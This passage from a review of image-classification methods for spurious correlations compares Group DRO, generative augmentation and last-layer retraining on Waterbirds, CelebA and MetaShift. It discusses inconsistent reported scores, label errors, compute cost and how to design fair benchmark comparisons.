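| Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 74.6% | – | 42.2% | – |

Group DRO's reported Waterbirds scores range over 13 points. SCER beats Group DRO by 12.6 points with the score that Park and colleagues took from Yang and colleagues, but trails it by 0.2 points with the score from Basu and colleagues. A method's reported improvement is therefore weak evidence that it works better unless the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

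Label errors also affect the comparison. When Jo and colleagues corrected the three mislabelled Waterbirds species, Group DRO's score rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. That change is larger than DDB's lead over Group DRO in the first table. Scores above about 90% on the original dataset partly reflect how well a classifier reproduces wrong labels.

### Compute cost

Few of these papers report complete running times. DDB's masking, editing and checking took from half an hour for MetaShift to five hours for CelebA, not counting the time to learn the new words and retrain the classifier. Fine-tuning SAGE's generator took about 60,000 training steps for Waterbirds and two million for CelebA, judging by the batch size Luo and colleagues report.

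The methods that use only real images take much less time. Last-layer retraining takes minutes once the network is trained. POTER computes its weights within seconds, even on the largest dataset tested, and then trains the classifier once.

Basu and colleagues got better average results when they fine-tuned their generators more. Averaged across three datasets and both bias ratios, worst-group accuracy was 71.3% with unmodified Stable Diffusion, 76.2% with one DreamBooth model per group and 79.1% with one per cluster. The 2.9-point gain from per-group to per-cluster models required three times as many models on Waterbirds and twenty times as many on CelebA.

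### A fair test

A fair comparison would give every method the same pretrained network, image crops, group labels and number of tuning attempts. If last-layer retraining may use labelled validation images, for example, a generative method should be allowed to train its own final layer on them too. Without group labels, one can tune for worst-class accuracy instead, which Yang and colleagues found surprisingly effective after training more than 10,000 models.

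To isolate the value of the generated images, researchers should change only the added images and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. They can answer a different question with each control below by comparing it with the same number of targeted synthetic images.

| Images added in the control | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Repeats of the real rare images | Whether new content helps beyond balance |
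| Rotated, cropped or recolored copies | Whether a generator adds more than simple distortions |
| Untargeted synthetic images | Whether aiming at the rare groups matters |
| Retrieved real photographs | Whether generating beats searching |

Each method also needs several complete runs that start again from the generator's fine-tuning, because fine-tuning and generation involve luck too.

The test images should be real, with checked labels and enough examples of the rarest group. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of that group. Detecting a two-point difference at the 95% level then takes about

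$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 960$$

images. CelebA has 1,749 blond men across its training, validation and test sets. One could divide the dataset into five parts, keep each celebrity's pictures together, and test on each part in turn. Every blond man would then serve as a test image once, and the standard error would fall from 2.6 points to about 0.8. The generator would have to be fine-tuned afresh for each part, because otherwise it could copy test images into the training set.

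One dataset is not enough, however. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated across methods. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. To describe how much a spurious attribute makes a task harder, they compute

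$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high K means reweighting makes the model much better at predicting the worst group's labels. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.18 for the indoor and outdoor version of MetaShift. Worst-group accuracy also varied little between methods on that version, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 13.9 on CelebA. Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K for one's own data and choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. Those results are probably a better guide than an average over all the benchmarks for a hospital or company deciding whether to pay for a generator.
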